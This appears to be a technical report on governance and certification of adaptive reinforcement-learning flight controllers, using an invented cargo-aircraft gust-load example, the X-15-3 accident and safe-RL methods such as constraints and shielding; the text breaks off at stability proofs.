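# Governance and assurance of adaptive reinforcement learning in safety-critical aerospace

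## Reinforcement learning, adaptation and how aircraft systems are approved

Reinforcement learning produces software by trial and reward. A program acts, usually in a simulator, a scoring rule rates the result, and a training process adjusts the program to make high-scoring behaviour more common. In an aircraft, this can produce a controller whose behaviour no engineer explicitly programmed. Aviation companies want machine learning, which includes reinforcement learning, for tasks that conventional engineering handles badly or only with heavy computation. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer give perception in poor visibility and prediction of the best flight path as examples. The three work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and the avionics maker Collins Aerospace, so they have an interest in seeing such products approved.

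Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that aviation's main approval standards assume engineers specify behaviour explicitly, trace it from requirement to code and check it with repeatable tests. A learned controller fits this assumption poorly, and one that keeps changing in service fits it even less well.

Controller design is the engineering that produces the software, including the choice of sensors, simulator and scoring rule. Assurance is the planned work and evidence that justify confidence that the software is acceptably safe. Governance consists of the rules, roles and decisions that determine who may approve, operate, change or withdraw it. Most of the disagreement about reinforcement learning in aircraft concerns assurance and governance, mainly how much testing can prove about a learned controller and who may approve changes to it once it is in service.

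### An invented example: a cargo aircraft in gusts

A hypothetical large cargo aircraft flies into a rising gust. Lift increases suddenly along the whole wing and bends it upward. The bending is worst at the root, where the wing joins the fuselage, and lift near the tips contributes most because it has the longest lever arm. The ailerons, hinged surfaces near the tips, normally move in opposite directions to roll the aircraft. If both swing up together for a second or so, they reduce lift at the tips and the root bends less. Conventional software can control this movement, but this aircraft uses software trained by reinforcement learning.

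The *state* is everything about the situation at one moment that affects what happens next, including airspeed, altitude, weight, the fuel in the wings, how far the wing has bent and how fast it is moving, and the gust itself. The sensors measure only part of this. Accelerometers and airspeed probes send readings many times a second, but nothing on board measures the stiffness of this particular wing or exactly how the freight is distributed. The *action* is the aileron movement the software commands. The *policy* is the trained function that turns sensor readings into an action. It is usually a neural network, which is a long chain of simple arithmetic, and its parameters are the numbers in that arithmetic.

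The *reward* is a score that the simulator computes after each action. The freighter's policy loses many points when the wing root bends sharply, a few when the ailerons move hard enough to wear their actuators, and a few more when the aircraft strays from its altitude. Training repeats a loop in which the simulator generates a gust, the policy commands the ailerons, the simulator computes the next state and the score, and the training process adjusts the policy's parameters slightly to favour actions that raised the total score. Over a very large number of simulated gusts, the policy learns to move the ailerons in ways that score well.

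No one supplies the correct aileron angle at any point in this loop. In supervised learning, the more familiar kind of machine learning, the training data include the right answers, such as images that people have labelled as airplanes, birds or drones, an example given by the aviation news outlet The Air Current. In reinforcement learning, engineers express their intentions only through the reward and the simulator. Without the penalty for aileron movement, a policy that kept the ailerons twitching throughout a smooth cruise might have scored as well as a steady one, and training would not have corrected it.

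### Four ways in which behaviour can change

Suppose the freighter's maker trains and tests the policy and wins approval for it. There are then four cases, which differ in what happens next to the parameters and to the way the policy uses its readings.

The parameters of a *frozen policy* do not change after approval, so every freighter in the fleet uses the same ones until someone replaces the software. The Air Current notes that a frozen model on suitable hardware may be deterministic, meaning that the same input, such as a set of sensor readings, always yields the same output, such as an aileron command. The first certification efforts in aviation concentrate on frozen models.

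*Memory-based adaptation* also leaves the parameters unchanged, but the policy bases each command on a running record of the last half-minute or so of flight as well as the latest readings. Suppose the freighter departs with heavy pallets and full wing tanks. In the first patch of rough air, the wing responds slowly to each aileron movement. The record now includes this slow response, so the policy moves the ailerons further for the rest of the rough air. The next day, with a light load, the same policy with the same parameters makes smaller movements. Identical readings can therefore lead to different commands, depending on what came before them.

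*Periodic retraining* happens on the ground, and the policy is frozen between releases. For example, the maker might collect recordings from the fleet, find that gusts on one mountain route are sharper than any in its simulator, train the policy on the new data and release a second version.

*In-flight learning* changes the policy's parameters during operation. A freighter, for example, might compute a reward from its strain sensors and adjust its policy as it flies. Two aircraft delivered with identical software would be running different software after a month on different routes, and the manufacturer would have tested neither version on the ground.

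The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* distinguishes "learned" AI from "learning" AI. A learned implementation is static in the operating environment. Developers train it offline and put that specific version through safety assurance before it enters operation. A learning implementation is dynamic in the operating environment because the learning mechanism is part of the system. The agency preferred these terms to "offline" and "online" learning because readers might take "online" to mean connected to the Internet.

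The kind of evidence a designer must provide depends on whether the AI is learned or learning. For learned AI, the designer can complete the assurance during design and validation, and monitoring in service is then part of the same continuing safety programme as the rest of the aircraft. For learning AI, the FAA reasons that nobody can qualify every version, so the assurance has to address the learning process. The agency still treats how to do this as a research problem.

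The freighter's frozen system clearly counts as "learned", and the system that keeps training in flight as "learning". A system that is retrained periodically also counts as "learned", because the FAA allows a designer to train it further on in-service data as long as each new version goes through safety assurance again, which limits how often the designer can release an update.

Memory-based adaptation is hard to classify because the FAA describes the boundary between learned and learning systems in two ways that conflict here. Under the main definition, a policy with memory is learned, because its parameters are static, the aircraft carries no learning mechanism, and there is one version to qualify. In a footnote to the same document, however, the critical question is whether an algorithm is "under the direct control of the designer" or "adapts in the operational environment". The freighter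 with memory fits both descriptions, since its designer set every parameter and its behaviour adapts in operation.

"Learned" seems a better label than "learning" for a policy with memory. Ordinary flight software also keeps a memory. An autopilot, for example, adds up a small persistent error to trim it out, and nobody calls that learning. But the label leaves open how much evidence is enough. Trying every possible combination of readings at a single instant would not fully test a policy whose response depends on the previous half-minute.

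### The applicant's claim and the authority's finding

A large cargo aircraft in the United States must meet part 25 of the federal aviation regulations, the airworthiness standards for transport aircraft, and its maker needs a type certificate, which is the approval of a design. Under section 21.20 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), the maker, as applicant, must show compliance with all applicable requirements, give the FAA the means by which it has shown this, and certify in a statement that it has complied. Under section 21.21, reproduced in ARSA's *Part 21* (2024), a trade association's training text, the applicant submits the type design, test reports and computations, and the certificate then depends on what the FAA finds. The applicant must also show compliance with any special conditions that the FAA prescribes for the product.

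Applicants usually rely on a *means of compliance*, a method the authority accepts for showing that a product meets a rule. The FAA describes many such methods in advisory circulars. The circulars are guidance, not law, and an applicant may propose another method.

Section 25.1309 is the central rule for aircraft systems. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a final rule of 27 August 2024, changed the part 25 requirements on system safety. Three days later, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) provided new guidance on section 25.1309. The first part of the section requires equipment to function properly throughout the normal operating envelope and in external conditions that the aircraft can reasonably be expected to meet, such as turbulence. The second part covers what happens when something goes wrong.

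Separate structural requirements govern whether a wing is strong enough, but the FAA applies section 25.1309 to any system a maker relies on to show that the structure meets them. Suppose one version of the freighter has a wing that can take every gust in the design requirements with the ailerons still, so the gust policy only reduces wear on the structure. Another version has a lighter wing that meets the strength requirements only because the policy sheds load. The rule covers the policy in both versions because it is installed equipment, but only in the lighter aircraft does the maker rely on it to show that the wing is strong enough.

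### Failure conditions and probability targets

The assessment examines *failure conditions*. The FAA defines a failure condition as one that affects the aircraft, its occupants or other people and is caused or contributed to by one or more failures or errors. The assessor has to take account of the phase of flight, adverse conditions and external events such as gusts. For the freighter, the assessor therefore asks what happens if the policy stops working and a severe gust then arrives. The result may be a modest loss of margin with the strong wing, but the loss of the aircraft with the light one. A malfunction that drove both ailerons down instead of up would add to the bending on either wing, so the assessor has to treat it separately from a loss of the function.

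Each failure condition falls into one of five classes, and more severe classes have lower allowed probabilities. The last column of the table gives the design assurance level, a grade for the rigour of the development work. The source for each class's letter is Rapita Systems, a software verification vendor.

| Failure condition | Effect | Allowed average probability per flight hour | Design assurance level |
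|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple fatalities, usually with loss of the aircraft | On the order of 10⁻⁹ or less | A |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margins; serious or fatal injury to a small number of people other than the flight crew | On the order of 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margins; possibly injuries | On the order of 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margins or slightly more work for the crew | On the order of 10⁻³ or less, for reference only | D |
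| No safety effect | Inconvenience at most | No requirement | E |

The *average probability per flight hour* is the number of times a condition is expected to occur over the life of every aircraft of the type, divided by the total hours those aircraft will fly. If 300 of the invented freighters each fly 60,000 hours, the fleet total is 18 million hours. At 10⁻⁵ per hour, a major condition would occur about 180 times across the fleet, or less than once per aircraft. At 10⁻⁷, a hazardous condition would occur about twice. At 10⁻⁹, the expected number of catastrophic events is 0.018, or roughly a 1-in-55 chance of one during the fleet's entire life. This is consistent with the FAA's accompanying verbal standard, that a catastrophic condition should not be anticipated during the total operational life of all aircraft of the type.

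The figures are approximate. "On the order of" allows a factor of two at the major level and a factor of three at the hazardous and catastrophic levels, so a calculated probability of 3 × 10⁻⁹ for a catastrophic failure could still pass. The FAA introduced the numbers in 1982, when the spread of safety-critical systems threatened to raise the chance of a catastrophic accident. It meant them to supplement engineering judgement, and meeting them is some evidence of compliance but may not be enough to establish it.

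Two further requirements would apply to the light-winged freighter. First, no single failure may produce a catastrophic condition, however improbable the failure is. The FAA makes an exception where the failure is catastrophic only in extremely remote operating or environmental conditions, but severe gusts that are merely uncommon would not qualify. Second, the maker must eliminate significant latent failures as far as is practical and shorten the exposure to those that remain. Latent failures are those that nobody detects when they occur. A gust system has little to do in smooth air, so a fault in it could go unnoticed for weeks. One accepted method keeps the product of the failure rate and the exposure time at or below 1/1000. A part that fails undetected once in 100,000 hours would then need a check at least every 100 hours.

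### Assurance levels and the standards behind them

Probability targets suit parts that break, such as actuators, because engineers can estimate how quickly they wear out from tests and service records. When a policy commands the wrong aileron movement after a rare sequence of gusts, it is doing what its parameters make it do, and every aircraft in the fleet carries the same parameters. In the FAA's terms, this is much closer to a development error (a mistake in requirements, design or implementation) than to a failure.

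Developers traditionally caught errors through exhaustive testing and direct inspection. The FAA accepts that exhaustive testing may be impossible or impractical for systems that perform complex functions or depend heavily on one another. For these systems, it allows applicants to use development assurance, which is planned and systematic work that gives adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected their errors. This work must be more rigorous when the possible effect on the aircraft is worse, and the letters in the table show the level required. The gust policy would probably need level A on the light wing, but it might need a less rigorous level on the strong wing unless the assessor concluded that a malfunction could overload that wing too.

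The one machine-learning approval that Bezzecchi and colleagues describe in detail is for a function near the low end of the criticality scale. Collins Aerospace, which employs one of the three, proposed a small neural network that suggests cruising altitudes to the pilot, replacing a heavier computation. The company sent the FAA a paper on the network's design, intended operating conditions, training data and test results. They then agreed on a means of compliance and recorded it in an issue paper, the document that the FAA uses to settle novel questions on a particular project. Collins had deliberately chosen a level D function that only advises the pilot. The case shows that an applicant and the FAA can agree on how to approve a learned function, but it offers little guidance on a policy that moves control surfaces by itself.

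Companies use three standards for most development assurance. SAE International's *Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2023), known as ARP4754B, covers the development of the aircraft and its systems, including checks that the requirements are right and that the design meets them. SAE's *Guidelines for Conducting the Safety Assessment Process on Civil Aircraft* (2023), known as ARP4761A, covers the analysis that identifies failure conditions and shows that the design meets its safety objectives. DO-178C, from the standards body RTCA, covers software. It sets objectives for each stage of development and describes the activities for meeting them and the evidence that developers must produce.

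Official recognition lags slightly behind the standards. The FAA circular *Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2011) accepts the 2010 edition of SAE's development standard, ARP4754A, as a method. A separate FAA circular, *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), covers the software standard. Under it, an applicant who chooses DO-178C should satisfy every objective for the assigned software level.

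The standards treat changes in service separately from original development. ARP4761A does not cover the safety assessment of products already in service, for which SAE has other documents. When a company modifies software approved under an older edition of DO-178, the FAA expects a change impact analysis, in which the company identifies what the modification affects and which checks it must carry out. This is manageable when a programmer has changed a few lines, but retraining the freighter's policy could change every parameter at once, and it is hard to see which of the original tests the maker could then safely skip.

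## Why adaptive behaviour weakens the usual safety evidence

Aviation's approval standards depend on engineers specifying and verifying a system's behaviour before it enters service. *Verification of Adaptive Systems* (Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues, 2016) examines how this approach is affected when software changes its own behaviour. NASA and Honeywell staff did the work for the FAA, which did not adopt it as policy. They define an adaptive system as one that changes its behaviour through an active feedback process when the system or its environment changes.

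Under that definition, the freighter that learns in flight and the one whose policy only keeps a memory of recent flight are both adaptive. A frozen policy without memory is not adaptive, but the usual safety evidence would still be weaker for it, because neural networks and reinforcement learning each cause some of the difficulty. A manufacturer that gives up in-flight learning therefore avoids only part of the problem.

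### A reward is not a requirement

A requirement for the gust software might be that the twisting load on the outer wing must stay below its limit in every gust the design rules specify. A design either meets this requirement or fails it. A reward instead gives each outcome a score, and training adjusts the software to get the highest total.

An aileron that swings up pushes the rear edge of the wing down, which twists the wing nose-up. Suppose the freighter's engineers left twisting out of the reward, perhaps because a separate loads team deals with it. Their reward deducts one point for every 1% of the bending limit that a gust uses and one for every degree of aileron movement. Two candidate policies hold altitude equally well and meet the same strong gust, with these invented results.

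| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Aileron movement | 12° | 20° |
| Bending at the wing root, as a share of its limit | 80% | 65% |
| Score | −80 − 12 = −92 | −65 − 20 = −85 |
| Twisting of the outer wing, as a share of its limit | 85% | 110% |

Policy B scores seven points better, so training would favour it, and it exceeds the twisting limit by a tenth.

Adding twisting to the reward helps only if the penalty is set correctly. If the engineers deduct one point for every 1% above the twisting limit, policy B falls to −95 and policy A scores higher. If they deduct half a point, policy B falls to −90 and still scores higher than policy A. A penalty that is large enough for one gust may also be too small over many. Suppose policy B beats policy A by seven points, before any deduction, in each of 100 gusts and exceeds the twisting limit, again by 10%, in only one of them. Its total lead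 is 700 points, so the engineers would have to deduct more than 70 points for every 1% of excess for policy A to score higher. The requirement does not allow this trade, because less bending in 99 gusts does not make up for one damaged wing.

Engineers would presumably test policy B against the twisting requirement after training and reject it. But they can only do so if somebody wrote the requirement down, and a limit may go unwritten because no programmer would have come near it. Training can reach such a limit because it searches through whatever behaviour the simulator permits and keeps what scores well, whereas a person writing a control rule by hand rarely produces a strange aileron movement by accident. A high score is therefore not evidence of compliance, and the written requirements probably have to be more complete than they would be for conventional software.

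Part of this difficulty is common to all machine learning. Bezzecchi and colleagues observe that the intended behaviour emerges implicitly from training, whereas conventional engineers write it down as "shall" statements. Reinforcement learning adds to the difficulty because it has no labelled answers, so a reviewer can inspect only the reward and the simulator.

### Traceability and coverage

Two other kinds of evidence fail for almost any neural network, whatever the training method. The first is traceability from requirement to code. In conventional gust software, one line might cap aileron movement at high speed, and the project's records would link that line to a numbered requirement. An auditor could then find out why the line exists, and engineers would know which lines to revisit if the requirement changed.

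A small network might have 20,000 parameters, and nobody could say what any one of them is for. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that this limits how directly developers can link requirements to implementation. Developers can still link the whole network to the whole list of requirements, but that gives an auditor very little to check.

The second is structural coverage, which measures how much of the code the requirements-based tests have exercised. Suppose the conventional software contains a special rule for flight with the flaps out, and every test takes place with the flaps in. The coverage report would show that no test had reached the rule. Either the engineers forgot a test or a requirement, or the code contains a function that nobody asked for. At level A, which the light-winged freighter would probably need, DO-178C also requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can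 change the outcome by itself.

A neural network uses all its neurons to process every reading, so it has no separate flaps-out rule that tests could miss. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that a single test case can yield 100% coverage. The freighter's maker could simulate one gentle gust and truthfully report full coverage without learning anything about severe gusts. Coverage therefore no longer distinguishes a thorough set of tests from a poor one.

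Without coverage it is hard to know when to stop testing, and two properties of networks make it harder. Monzon Diaz, a certification expert at Airbus Defence and Space, describes both in *Toward a Regulatory Framework to Certify Artificial Intelligence Applications in Aviation*. He accepts that a trained model is formally deterministic, but considers its response to a new input unpredictable in advance. He also warns that a small change in the input can produce a significantly different output, especially in classification, such as deciding whether an image shows a runway light. A gust policy gives a continuous command, so it may be less prone to sudden jumps, but its maker would have to demonstrate that.

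The other property is that developers convert networks after training them. They train on powerful computers, often with programming languages and tools that they could not use on an aircraft, and then convert the network to run on limited avionics hardware. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that the conversion can introduce subtle discrepancies, so evidence gathered on the training computer may describe a slightly different function from the one that flies.

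SAE and its European counterpart EUROCAE published a joint statement of concerns about machine learning in aircraft systems. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the statement concludes that traditional development assurance methods are not sufficient on their own. These methods still catch errors in the code that runs the network, the sensors that feed it and the system around it.

### Actions that change the test conditions

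A policy that moves the ailerons to counter gusts affects its own later inputs. Each aileron movement changes how far the wing bends and how fast it swings back, and those become the policy's next readings. A runway-detection network, by contrast, does not affect which runways appear in front of the camera, so a test set of runway images stays valid when the manufacturer replaces one version of the network with another.

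Suppose the maker records 1,000 gust encounters with version 1 of the policy, which moves the ailerons gently. The wingtips exceed a chosen speed in only three of them. Version 2 moves the ailerons sooner and harder, and the wingtips exceed that speed in 150 of its first 1,000 encounters. Even if version 1 handled every gust safely, its record is almost no evidence of how version 2 copes when the wingtips are moving fast, because it includes only three such encounters.

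Replaying the old recordings through version 2 does not solve this. It shows the maker what version 2 would command first, but once that command differs from version 1's, the rest of the recording shows the wing responding to movements that version 2 did not make.

The same effect occurs in training, because the training data come from earlier versions of the policy acting in the simulator. If an early version happened to score badly with large aileron movements and stopped making them, later versions may rarely have encountered the situations that follow such movements. Those situations could still arise in service, for example after a sensor fault.

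Any feedback controller, including an ordinary autopilot, influences the conditions it meets. But engineers can analyse an autopilot's rules together with the equations of the aircraft, so they can usually estimate what a modest change will do before they test it. They have no such estimate for a retrained network. The maker can run every new version through the same simulated gusts, which makes the comparison between versions fair again, but the evidence then depends on the simulator.

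### When the tested version is no longer in service

A test result applies to the whole fleet only while every aircraft runs the version that engineers tested. Learning in service changes the version on each aircraft. If 300 freighters each make two flights a day and update their policies after every flight, the fleet produces 600 new versions a day and 18,000 in 30 days, all derived from the version the manufacturer tested.

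Most of the later versions should suit their own aircraft better, which is the reason for adapting, but a policy can lose one ability while gaining another. A freighter that spends a month in smooth air over the ocean might adjust its parameters to reduce aileron wear and lose some of its response to sharp mountain gusts. The maker tested mountain gusts before delivery, but with the earlier parameters.

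Memory-based adaptation weakens test evidence because the policy's behaviour depends on what its memory holds. If the policy remembers one sensor for 30 seconds at 20 readings a second, it holds 600 readings. Even if each reading could take only ten values, there would be 10⁶⁰⁰ possible memories. Nearly all of these are physically impossible, since a wing cannot move at random, but no one could test a meaningful fraction of the rest. The manufacturer therefore has to argue that the memories it tested resemble the ones that will occur in flight.

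One common proposal is to monitor the system in service. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026), based on expert interviews and a review of the standards, includes drift monitoring, in which the operator checks a model's inputs and outputs for departures from the training baseline. This suits a frozen policy well. When a policy learns in flight, however, its outputs are meant to move away from the baseline, so a departure could be either a fault or intended adaptation.

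The same paper attributes "adaptive and non-deterministic characteristics" to AI in general. That is too broad, since a frozen gust policy may be neither adaptive nor non-deterministic. The problems vary between systems, and a controller can have the problems of adaptation without containing a neural network.

| Problem | Network trained on labelled examples, then frozen | Policy trained by reinforcement learning, then frozen | Policy that keeps training in flight | Self-adjusting controller without a neural network |
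|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters do not trace to requirements | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Structural coverage shows little | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reward takes the place of a statement of intent | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Its actions shape the conditions it meets | Only if its output steers the aircraft | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tested configuration changes in service | No | No | Yes | Yes |

### The loss of X-15-3

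The clearest historical case, the X-15-3 accident, belongs in the last column. The X-15 was a rocket aircraft launched from a B-52 bomber. NASA and the US Air Force flew it 199 times between 1959 and 1968. Only the third of the three aircraft, X-15-3, carried the MH-96, a "self-adaptive" flight control system from Minneapolis-Honeywell. X-15-3 broke up on 15 November 1967, killing its pilot, Major Michael Adams. In *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014) call it the only flight accident to kill a crew member on a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system.

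The MH-96 adjusted its gains, the numbers that set how strongly a controller reacts to an error. If the pilot commands a pitch rate of 5° per second and the aircraft pitches at only 3° per second, the error is 2° per second, and a higher gain moves the control surfaces further to remove it. In thin air the surfaces have little to push against, so the controller must use a high gain. In dense air the same gain makes the aircraft overshoot, correct, overshoot the other way and start to shake. The X-15 flew through both thin and dense air within minutes, which is why the MH-96 changed its gains during flight.

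Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, rebuilt the system in simulation from published descriptions. Their version takes the controller's own output, keeps only the part that oscillates at around half a cycle per second, where they expected instability to show, and measures its size. It then subtracts a fixed threshold:

*y* = |filtered output| − threshold

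The system lowered the gain when *y* was positive and raised it when *y* was negative, so the gain stayed about as high as it could go without shaking the aircraft. Pilots generally rated X-15-3 as highly as the other two aircraft or higher, most noticeably during re-entry, when conditions changed fastest.

Barshi, Statler and Orr reconstruct the last flight almost second by second in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. One minute after launch, at about 90,000 feet, the motor of an experiment in the right wingtip began arcing and disturbed the electrical system for nearly three minutes. Adams reported warning lights for his flight computer and instruments, and later the loss of his pitch and roll dampers. During a planned wing-rocking manoeuvre the aircraft began to drift slowly to the right. Just after the peak, at about 261,000 feet, he took direct control of the small thrusters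 that steer the aircraft in thin air. He was supposed to disengage the MH-96 at that point, but the evidence indicates that he forgot.

The aircraft entered a spin, recovered after three revolutions and went into an inverted dive at 45 degrees. Seven seconds later the MH-96 entered a limit cycle, a self-sustaining oscillation that drove the control surfaces back and forth to the ends of their travel at their maximum rate of 26° per second. The aircraft began to break up 17 seconds after that. Barshi and colleagues conclude that the loads from this oscillation destroyed the aircraft.

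Barshi and colleagues treat the adaptive system as one of several causes, and not the first. The arcing came from equipment that nobody had environmentally tested, because management did not consider it flight-critical. The flight would very likely have been recoverable if ground control had aborted it at the first clear signs of malfunction. The official Air Force–NASA investigation board speculated that Adams was prone to spatial disorientation. Barshi and colleagues found no evidence that disorientation affected him during the boost phase or the experiments, and they put more weight on failed instruments and an extremely high workload.

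Dydek and colleagues simulated the accident by assuming that the electrical disturbance cut the effectiveness of the right-hand combined elevator and aileron by 80%. Their simulated aircraft drifted in heading by about 15 degrees, fell into a spin and did not recover, and the controller's gains went into a limit cycle. They infer that the aircraft had become too different from the model behind the controller for gain adjustments to rescue it. However, they had no recorded data from the flight and worked from radio transcripts. In the real flight, the wing-rocking manoeuvre was excessive and Adams came out of the spin, but neither happened in their simulation. Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014), in *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, used reconstructed flight data and a simulation of the control system. They blame interactions among electrical, flight control and instrument failures, which seems the better-supported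 account.

One accident with this many causes is weak evidence that adaptive control is dangerous in general. It is better evidence that a system can have a good flight record and still have a dangerous flaw. The accident happened on the aircraft's 65th flight. Engineers already knew that the MH-96 tended to oscillate when its gain was at or near the maximum, but earlier flights had evidently not convinced them that this was disqualifying. Whether the system reached that state depended on the whole course of a flight, and no earlier flight had included an electrical fault, a spin and a dive in that order. NASA did not abandon adaptive control, and its *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge* reports that an adaptive control system planned for the Space Launch System rocket borrows concepts from the X-15.

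### Neural networks on an F-15

NASA later flew neural networks that adapted in flight on a heavily modified F-15 fighter, in its Intelligent Flight Control System project. The project aimed to help a pilot keep control of an aircraft after damage or a major failure. In the first phase, the networks mainly estimated the aircraft's aerodynamic characteristics. In the second, in the mid-2000s, networks adjusted the control commands directly to reduce the difference between the aircraft's response and a reference model's. Engineers imitated damage, for instance by locking one of the moving tail surfaces, and compared the aircraft's handling with and without the adaptation.

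The project showed that such a system could fly on a piloted aircraft, but not how a manufacturer could certify one for passengers or freight. The aircraft kept its conventional control system as a backup, and the team limited the conditions in which the networks could act. These precautions let the team protect the pilot without having to prove that the networks would always adapt correctly.

Neither the F-15 nor the X-15 used modern reinforcement learning. The X-15's MH-96 controller changed only gains, following a rule its designers had written. The F-15's networks changed many parameters, but they did this to reduce a measured error, without a reward or a trial-and-error search through possible behaviour. The two programmes are therefore relevant to the bottom rows of the table above, but they provide no evidence about a policy that exploits a flaw in its reward.

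Jacklin (2008) reviewed five decades of work in *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software*. He found that truly adaptive systems, with learning algorithms, had flown on research aircraft but had not reached commercial use, and he attributed this to the certification process. Commercial aircraft instead used gain scheduling, in which engineers choose the gains in advance for each combination of flight conditions and the software looks them up in a table. Like an adaptive aircraft, a gain-scheduled one behaves differently at different speeds, but engineers set every value in the table before the first delivery.

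### The DO-178C objectives that adaptive software strains

Between 2013 and 2016, three reports compared adaptive systems with the software standard in detail. *Certification Considerations for Adaptive Systems* (Bhattacharyya, Cofer and colleagues, 2015), a study by Rockwell Collins and Smart Information Flow Technologies for NASA, surveyed the algorithms proposed for civil aviation, sorted them by type and identified the certification gaps for each. It traces the barriers to one idea in current certification, that correct behaviour must be "completely specified and verified prior to operation". Cofer's recent comparison of American and European rules, written with Bezzecchi, raises much the same concern a decade later.

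Several groups of DO-178C objectives depend on that idea, and the freighter that learns in flight would struggle to meet each of them. Developers must show that their requirements are accurate, consistent and verifiable. The freighter's maker could not write a verifiable requirement for the aileron command that follows a given set of readings, because the correct command will differ next month. It could write requirements for outcomes, such as a limit on wing bending, and for the learning process, such as a limit on how much the parameters may change in one flight.

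Developers must also show that the code traces to requirements and that tests have covered its structure. The code that updates the parameters is short, ordinary software that engineers wrote by hand, so they can trace every line and cover every branch. Developers could meet these objectives in full for the learning code and still have no evidence about the parameters it will produce, which determine how the ailerons move.

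Requirements-based testing is the hardest kind of evidence to preserve when software adapts. *Regulatory Considerations for Adaptive Systems*, a 2013 NASA contractor report, finds that the standard's whole method of requirements-based testing assumes non-adaptive software. A pass shows that the software responded correctly on the day of the test. For conventional software that result is effectively permanent, but the freighter's next flight may replace the parameters that were tested. The report reviews the affected objectives and suggests additional ways to satisfy them.

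Wilkinson and colleagues at Honeywell assessed how one specific adaptive controller affected each DO-178C objective. They concluded that deciding how the standard applies is extremely difficult for adaptive systems in general but possible for a particular one. They also proposed extra system-level objectives to ensure that the software could be adequately verified. An applicant therefore has to decide what may adapt, and within what bounds, while the aircraft is still being designed, rather than leave this to its programmers.

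That approach can work for a single project, but it does not produce a general standard. Rushby (2009), in *A Safety-Case Approach for Certifying Adaptive Systems*, explains why one may be slow to arrive. Standards such as DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C, work well in conservative fields because they build on long experience and the lessons of earlier systems. He expects them to work less well where innovation outpaces experience. A committee writing a standard for in-flight reinforcement learning could draw on a few research programmes but no service record from an airline or freight operator.

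## What a provably safe controller does and does not settle

Reinforcement learning has no service record in flight, and some control researchers would offer a mathematical proof instead. A proof can cover every gust up to a stated strength, not only those somebody thought to test, and some proofs hold whatever the software learns later. If the freighter's maker could prove that no version of its policy can overload the wing, the 18,000 untested versions the fleet produces each month would matter much less.

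### Limits on the average flight

Constrained reinforcement learning keeps the reward and adds a second score, the cost, with a ceiling on it. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) defines the problem as finding the policy with the highest reward among those that keep the expected cost under the ceiling. The freighter's engineers could add one point of cost for every 1% by which a gust takes the wing past its bending limit, and cap the expected points per flight. They would then no longer have to guess how large a penalty must be to outweigh the reward.

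The resulting guarantee limits the average cost. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that its constraint does not guarantee a cost below the ceiling on every run. Its theorem also shows that, with high probability, every policy selected during training meets the ceiling on average, but that probability describes the randomness of training, not the risk of a flight. *SteinGate* (2026) warns that a policy can satisfy such a constraint by offsetting rare catastrophes with many safe runs. If the freighter's ceiling is an average of 0.1 points per flight, a policy that stays within the bending limit on 999 flights and exceeds it by 100% on the next, breaking a wing, meets the ceiling exactly.

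The FAA's target for catastrophic failures is an average. If engineers assigned one penalty point to each lost aircraft and capped the average at 10⁻⁹ points per hour, the constraint would match the target. It would be hard to show that a policy meets this limit. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* estimates the average from a finite number of simulated runs, and at this rate engineers would expect to simulate a billion hours before seeing one loss. *SteinGate* gives extreme outcomes more weight during training, which should produce better policies, but engineers would still have to estimate how rare those outcomes are. Constrained training therefore seems a sensible way to build the gust policy, but a weak way to prove that the policy is safe.

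### Blocking unsafe actions

A shield restricts what the policy can do at each moment. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes shields that give the policy a list of safe actions to choose from and shields that overwrite the policy's choice only if it is unsafe. Shielding can support a much stronger claim than a limit on the average. The shield in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) is built so that the policy cannot reach an unsafe state as long as the environment is compatible with the shield's specification.

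The shield needs a model of an action's consequences to decide whether to block it. The 2017 framework assumes that its designers already have a suitable abstraction of the environment. *Automata Learning meets Shielding* (2022) states that shielding requires a complete and accurate model, and that one is rarely available. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) avoids the need for a complete model by training a second function to estimate the probability that a whole sequence of actions will end safely. This made training considerably safer on simulated navigation tasks. On the freighter, however, the long-range part of the safety claim would depend on another learned estimate. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026), a case study on the F-16 fighter, argues that constrained optimisation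 and shielding reduce violations but usually lack formal probabilistic guarantees, especially under abrupt changes.

*Forward-Invariant Policy Classes for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Multicopter Control* (2026) restricts a learned policy to choosing among a small library of conventional control laws. Before flight, engineers prove that each law keeps the aircraft inside the same chosen safe set of states, so switching between laws is also safe. The demonstration is limited to a quadcopter holding a hover, but the method suits in-flight learning unusually well because the proof depends only on the library and stays valid however the policy's parameters change.

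A shield that engineers build as a separate monitor, with its own approval, raises further questions about independence and cost.

### Stability proofs

Designers of adaptive controllers instead aim to prove that errors stay bounded while the controller adjusts itself. They usually do this by defining a Lyapunov function, a quantity that behaves like the energy of the error, and showing that it shrinks whenever it is large.

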